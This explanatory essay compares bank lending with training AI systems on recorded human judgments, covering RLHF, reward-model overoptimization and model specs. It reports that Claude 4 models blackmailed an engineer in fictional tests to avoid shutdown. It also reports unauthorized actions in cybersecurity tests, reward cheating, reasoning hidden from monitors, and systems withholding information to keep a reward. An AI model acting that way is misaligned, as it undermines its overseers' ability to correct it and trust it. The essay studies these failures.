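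Better writing can also reveal ability that poor writing hid. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of entrepreneurs and job applicants, found that generative AI can make strong and weak candidates harder to distinguish in some settings and easier in others. The AI helped experts more than non-experts, particularly among people from countries where English is not the main language. A baker who knows her business but writes poor English might be able to use it to explain how the roadworks affected her sales.

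### What the officer is still needed for

Language models can read much of the soft information that people write down or say on a recording, and some of the context that gives it meaning. A bank that replaces a formula with a language model should therefore lose less than the older lending studies suggest. The loan officer's advantage in interpreting a file has shrunk, so his time is better spent noticing what isn't in the file, asking unplanned questions and checking claims that take no effort to make.

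The bank can borrow Liu and Liu's method to test whether its model uses what he brings back. It could take old transcripts, replace one important remark in each with a neutral one and see whether the recommendation changes. If the recommendation stays the same, the model's ability to quote the remark doesn't show that it uses it. If the recommendation changes, the bank still has to check whether it changed in the right direction, which depends on what the model's training has led it to favor.

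## AI systems trained on recorded human judgments

A language model's response to the baker's interview depends on how a company trained it. The objective for a model that predicts loan defaults comes from a definition of default and a file of old loans. Nobody can define a good answer that precisely for a general AI system, which may have to advise the baker, write the bank's letters and fix the bank's software. Companies therefore have people or other AI models choose the best of several answers, and build an objective from those choices.

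### From a comparison to an objective

The process starts with a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. It can continue a letter or an argument, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful. Companies usually train it next on examples of good answers and then on people's comparisons of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

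Suppose the baker asks whether she should borrow $60,000 for an oven, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is a confident yes with a tidy repayment plan. Answer B is a question about who now does the work of the partner who left. A rater picks A, and the company stores that choice as a preference label.

A separate reward model then learns to give every answer a score, r, that fits thousands of such labels. The usual formula is

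chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one, and a 1-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73%. The model can also score answers that no rater has seen, which makes the method affordable.

Finally, the company trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, derives what a standard version of this does:

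new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × score) ÷ Z

Here β is the strength of the optimization, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The score is now the measured objective.

In some variations, a model replaces the rater and compares answers against written principles. Companies also reward results that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests.

### What one label leaves out

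The rater codifies a judgment by turning a reaction into a choice, and the reward model codifies it further by turning many raters' choices into one score. The label in the example records only that the rater chose A over B. It leaves out how strongly the rater preferred A, whether the rater knows anything about bakeries, and why the rater chose A, which was perhaps just because it was longer. It also leaves out any better answer the rater never saw, and what the baker would think of the advice two years later.

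Disagreement among raters is also lost. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B. The reward model fits this with a score gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.4. The gap would be the same whether every rater was nearly indifferent or 60 were certain of A and 40 equally certain of B. If the language model started out equally likely to write either answer, a reward weight β of 1 makes it write A 60% of the time. A β of 10 raises that to 98%, so the answer that 40% of raters preferred almost disappears.

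### The argument from lending

The lending evidence suggests an argument about AI systems trained in this way:

1. Training gives the system only recorded judgments.
2. The records omit part of what the principals intend.
3. Optimization exploits the omission.
4. Deployment doesn't correct it.

If all four premises hold, making the system better at its measured objective will make it serve its principals worse. The argument depends on all four, so someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, independently of the others, should give the whole argument about 41%.

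### Unstated context in human writing

Training uses only records almost by definition, since a model learns nothing from a conversation that nobody recorded. But a language model's records include far more than its labels. A model that predicts loan defaults has a few hundred facts about each borrower, whereas a language model has trained on bankruptcy judgments, advice columns and novels about family businesses. The people who label its answers don't have to explain why ruining such a business is bad. They only have to favor answers that show some concern about it, because the model has already learned in detail what that concern involves.

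*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that a system can learn more than its training examples contain. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Although the AI itself faced the dilemma in the tests and had to act, its rate of misbehavior across three such tests fell from 22% to about 1%.

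The same study shows that unstated context can also be harmful. Most of Claude 4's training in good behavior consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that when the model had to act as an agent, it relied instead on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehavior, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

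A model will probably fill the gaps in its labels, but what it fills them with depends on what people happened to write. General text also contains plenty about business partners who leave, but nothing about why the baker's partner left. Training on vast amounts of text therefore does little to provide Hayek's knowledge of particular circumstances, which someone still has to supply.

Knowing what people care about also does not guarantee that a system will act on it. In the terms used for the bank, broad training on text reduces the information loss, but the goal loss depends on which of the many motives in that text the later training selects.

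### Implied terms

Labels omit part of what people want, but so does nearly every contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, yet neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. They match the reasons why contracts have gaps with reasons why an AI system's rewards do:

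| Contracts | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | Designers can't foresee every side effect |
| Drafting takes effort | So does engineering |
| A court can't verify some facts | No known method can teach some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| A judge can settle disputes later | A third party might fill the gaps |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. This conclusion supports the second premise, but their explanation of why contracts work anyway is the best objection to that premise.

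A contract includes more than its written terms. Courts add terms that the parties left out, and custom and reputation have much the same effect without a court. The mover who walks around the vase is following an implied term, since he could lose money, future work or his self-respect if he broke it. Both sides know this in advance, so they are willing to sign an incomplete contract. An omission from the labels might be equally harmless if the system could fill it in.

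The implied terms vary too much to write them all into the system. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need. It may be wrong again if those patients believe the vase is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore wanted AI systems that could work out what a particular community would condemn. This was a research agenda in 2018, but language models can now do a good deal of it, since customs and court decisions are among the things people write about most.

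But the mover also follows implied terms because he can be made to pay damages if he breaks them, whereas a model pays none. Its maker can lose customers or a lawsuit and then retrain it, but this enforcement comes late and only for harms that have consequences for the maker.

Economists sometimes advise a principal who can't write a good contract to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI. A system that tags photographs on a social network could be rewarded for advertising revenue, staff retention and the absence of bad publicity as well as for correct tags. The reward would then reflect some harms it would otherwise omit, such as an offensive tag that drives users away, but not harms to people whose complaints affect none of those measures.

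### Whose judgments count

LaCroix describes misalignment along three axes: how well the system's formal target captures the real goal (objectives), how well people can observe, predict and verify what the system does (information), and whose goals count (principals).

The principals axis matters more for a general system than for a bank's default model, which serves only the bank. A language model serves the company that made it, the bank that rents it and the baker who talks to it, and it can be well aligned with one and badly aligned with another. LaCroix objects that RLHF mostly aligns models with average preferences and smooths over legitimate disagreement, as in the example of the 100 raters. He accepts that companies could preserve disagreement, for instance by modeling different evaluators separately, but thinks the demand for a single consistent product discourages this.

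He also proposes that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, are used more widely and affect a greater variety of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, was comparatively easy to align because it had a narrow goal and few people had a direct stake in it. The hypothesis is convincing about conflicts between principals but less so about objectives, because the most general systems also have the most unstated context to draw on.

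Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, tested which values a model's training favors and how far an organization can change them. He wrote 20 business decisions, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can keep producing or stop to find the source. He asked each model 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition. In a reversal, a model that had favored the cautious option chose the commercial one most of the time under pressure.

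| Model | Decisions where it favored caution | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| The same model after training to follow instructions | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Park concludes that the vendor's training narrows the recommendations an organization can get and that better prompts can't fix this. The two Llama models are the best evidence because they share an architecture and differ only in their later training.

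However, the base model may have been less flexible than it looks. It chose the cautious option 49% of the time overall, which is close to chance. Answers picked by a fair coin would "reverse" in 44% of Park's comparisons, regardless of the pressure. Some of the contrast therefore arises because the base model had no consistent preference, while the other model did.

Park also gives a formula for how far a model's behavior has to shift before it reverses. If it chooses caution with probability p under neutral wording, the minimum shift is

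−½ ln[4p(1 − p)]

The shift needed to reverse a decision is 0.5 when p is 90% and 1.6 when p is 99%. For the trained Llama model, pressure reversed two of the four decisions that needed a shift below 0.3 and none of the nine that needed more than 1. A bank could easily calculate this shift as a check before it relies on a model, although it is unsurprising that decisions near 50% are easier to reverse.

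The rigidity isn't necessarily a fault. GPT-5 mini never reversed its decisions about physical safety or honesty, and many organizations would want an employee who did the same. Park deliberately used short prompts, so the study can't show what a detailed and well-justified company policy would achieve. He also tested small models that newer ones have surpassed.

His other experiment is more informative about whose values are in the training. He asked both Llama models to rank five groups in eight decisions, such as cutting costs. The base model put shareholders first 69% of the time, and the trained model did so 28% of the time. Customers came first 8% of the time with the base model and 42% with the trained one. The ranking was almost as lopsided after training as before, so training had replaced one set of priorities with another. A bank that rents a model also gets a set of priorities,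 even if it hasn't checked what they are.

### Whether optimization exploits the omission

Optimizing an incomplete objective does harm when raising the score reduces something the objective leaves out, or when the highest scores are mostly errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that reward models can fail this way. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first and then fell.

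When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed the formula

true score = d(a − bd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With an invented a of 1 and b of 0.25, the results would be:

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
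| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem, which suggests that a company can postpone the decline by spending more on both.

These experiments measured only what the smaller model failed to learn from the labels. The large model both supplied the labels and judged the result, so nothing could be missing from its own judgment. With human raters, anything they care about but never express in a choice would also be lost, and an experiment of this design can't detect that loss.

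Kutasov and colleagues report a different, more recent failure of a reward model. They wanted good examples of an AI refusing to do something unethical. When they used a language model to check for the refusal and choose examples, misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing them by the score of the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. They think the reward model was poorly calibrated on what good behavior looks like in such situations. If so, the more likely cause is a lack of relevant labels, since the experiment didn't push the score to an extreme.

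The researchers' diagnosis of the blackmail fits poorly with the third premise. They concluded that it happened mainly because Claude's training hadn't covered situations of this kind, and mostly not because the training had accidentally rewarded such behavior. Further reinforcement learning on harmlessness made the models behave better. The blackmail therefore looks more like a result of missing information than of a system exploiting its objective.

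Other failures fit the premise better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes unauthorized actions by Claude models during cybersecurity tests partly to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Kutasov and colleagues also say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

Companies have optimized models against imperfect scores for years, and most of the results are still useful. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Both views make sense if today's training stops before the true score falls very far.

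### Whether deployment corrects it

A bank finds out within a few years which of its loans failed, but a company that makes a language model mostly finds out whether users liked the answers. A baker who follows the model's confident advice and loses her bakery probably won't go back and change her rating. People who never used the system have even less chance to correct it. LaCroix gives the example of software that sends police to neighborhoods with many past arrests. More police make more arrests, which seem to confirm the software's prediction. The residents, who could dispute it, have the least access to the system.

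People's behavior may also change before anyone records it. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) point out that future models will train on the choices of people current models have advised. Removing machine-written text from the training data wouldn't solve this, because the people would have changed. The bank has the same difficulty when it retrains on loans made without interviews. But Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most studies so far measure whether people consult AI, and few observe people handing over important decisions. Different models and personalized advice might also keep people's choices varied.

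Still, companies do correct their models. Anthropic found the blackmail in its own tests, investigated it and changed its training, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on those tests. One ordinary reason to leave a contract incomplete is also that the parties plan to revise it. The premise is false as a general claim, so it is more useful to ask which omissions companies notice.

Correcting a fault by training on scenarios like the test may not correct it elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had broader training. In the experiments, training on near-copies of the test likewise improved the test score but not the results of a separate audit. The training had made the test another measured objective, so it was less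 useful for detecting problems.

Problems with a model may also become harder to notice. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People may then catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. His team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity instead. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield foresaw a worse difficulty, that a system that expected people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep the reward it had.

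### Teaching reasons as well as verdicts

When a label omits the rater's reasons, a company can try adding them to the training data. Suppose a model is trained on an example in which an officer refuses to lend against the baker's house. It might learn to refuse loans secured on homes, to refuse anyone whose sales have fallen, or to avoid helping a customer ruin herself. All three fit the example equally well. Researchers at Anthropic think this ambiguity is why training on examples of good behavior can fail to carry over to new situations. They propose training the model on documents that explain the intended principles and the reasons for them before training it on the examples.

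Kutasov and colleagues' results support the idea. Examples in which the AI also discussed the ethical considerations reduced the rate of misbehavior to 3%, compared with 15% for simple refusals. The conversations about users' dilemmas did as well as the largest set of such examples, using one twenty-eighth as much text. The most important step in preparing those conversations was having Claude rewrite each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

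The rewritten answers may have been better in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They worried that a model might memorize the constitution without acting on it, but models that answered open-ended questions about values well also tended to blackmail less. The models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so the training had not fully worked.

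These experiments used older models, and Lindsey's assessment in December 2026 was less encouraging. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues had also found that much training doesn't carry over, and that researchers have to run experiments to discover which kinds do.

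OpenAI has moved in a similar direction with its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, groups the guidance under five values. A model should serve what people intend, do as little harm as it can, be open about what it knows and does, help people decide for themselves, and take care over its work and those it affects. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says a new part of the Spec explains how a model should use earlier conversations and other context to understand what people want. With this guidance, OpenAI is trying to recover some of what a literal instruction leaves out.

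Writing down better principles doesn't make a model follow them. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters, OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

Judgment also brings back the problem of agents who substitute their own goals. The Spec, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases nobody anticipated, but it also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". It says the model should point out what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to her. If the baker wants to pledge her house, the model should tell her that she could lose it, whereas the officer who turned her down made the decision for her.

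Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. The baker's house becomes a difficult case if the bank has told its AI system not to discourage applicants. The Spec lets developers direct a model within limits set by OpenAI, and lets users direct it within limits set by the developer. The bank's instruction might reasonably stop the system from criticizing the bank's interest rates. Whether the system should also withhold a warning about the house depends on what the bank meant by "discourage", and the bank may never have considered that question.
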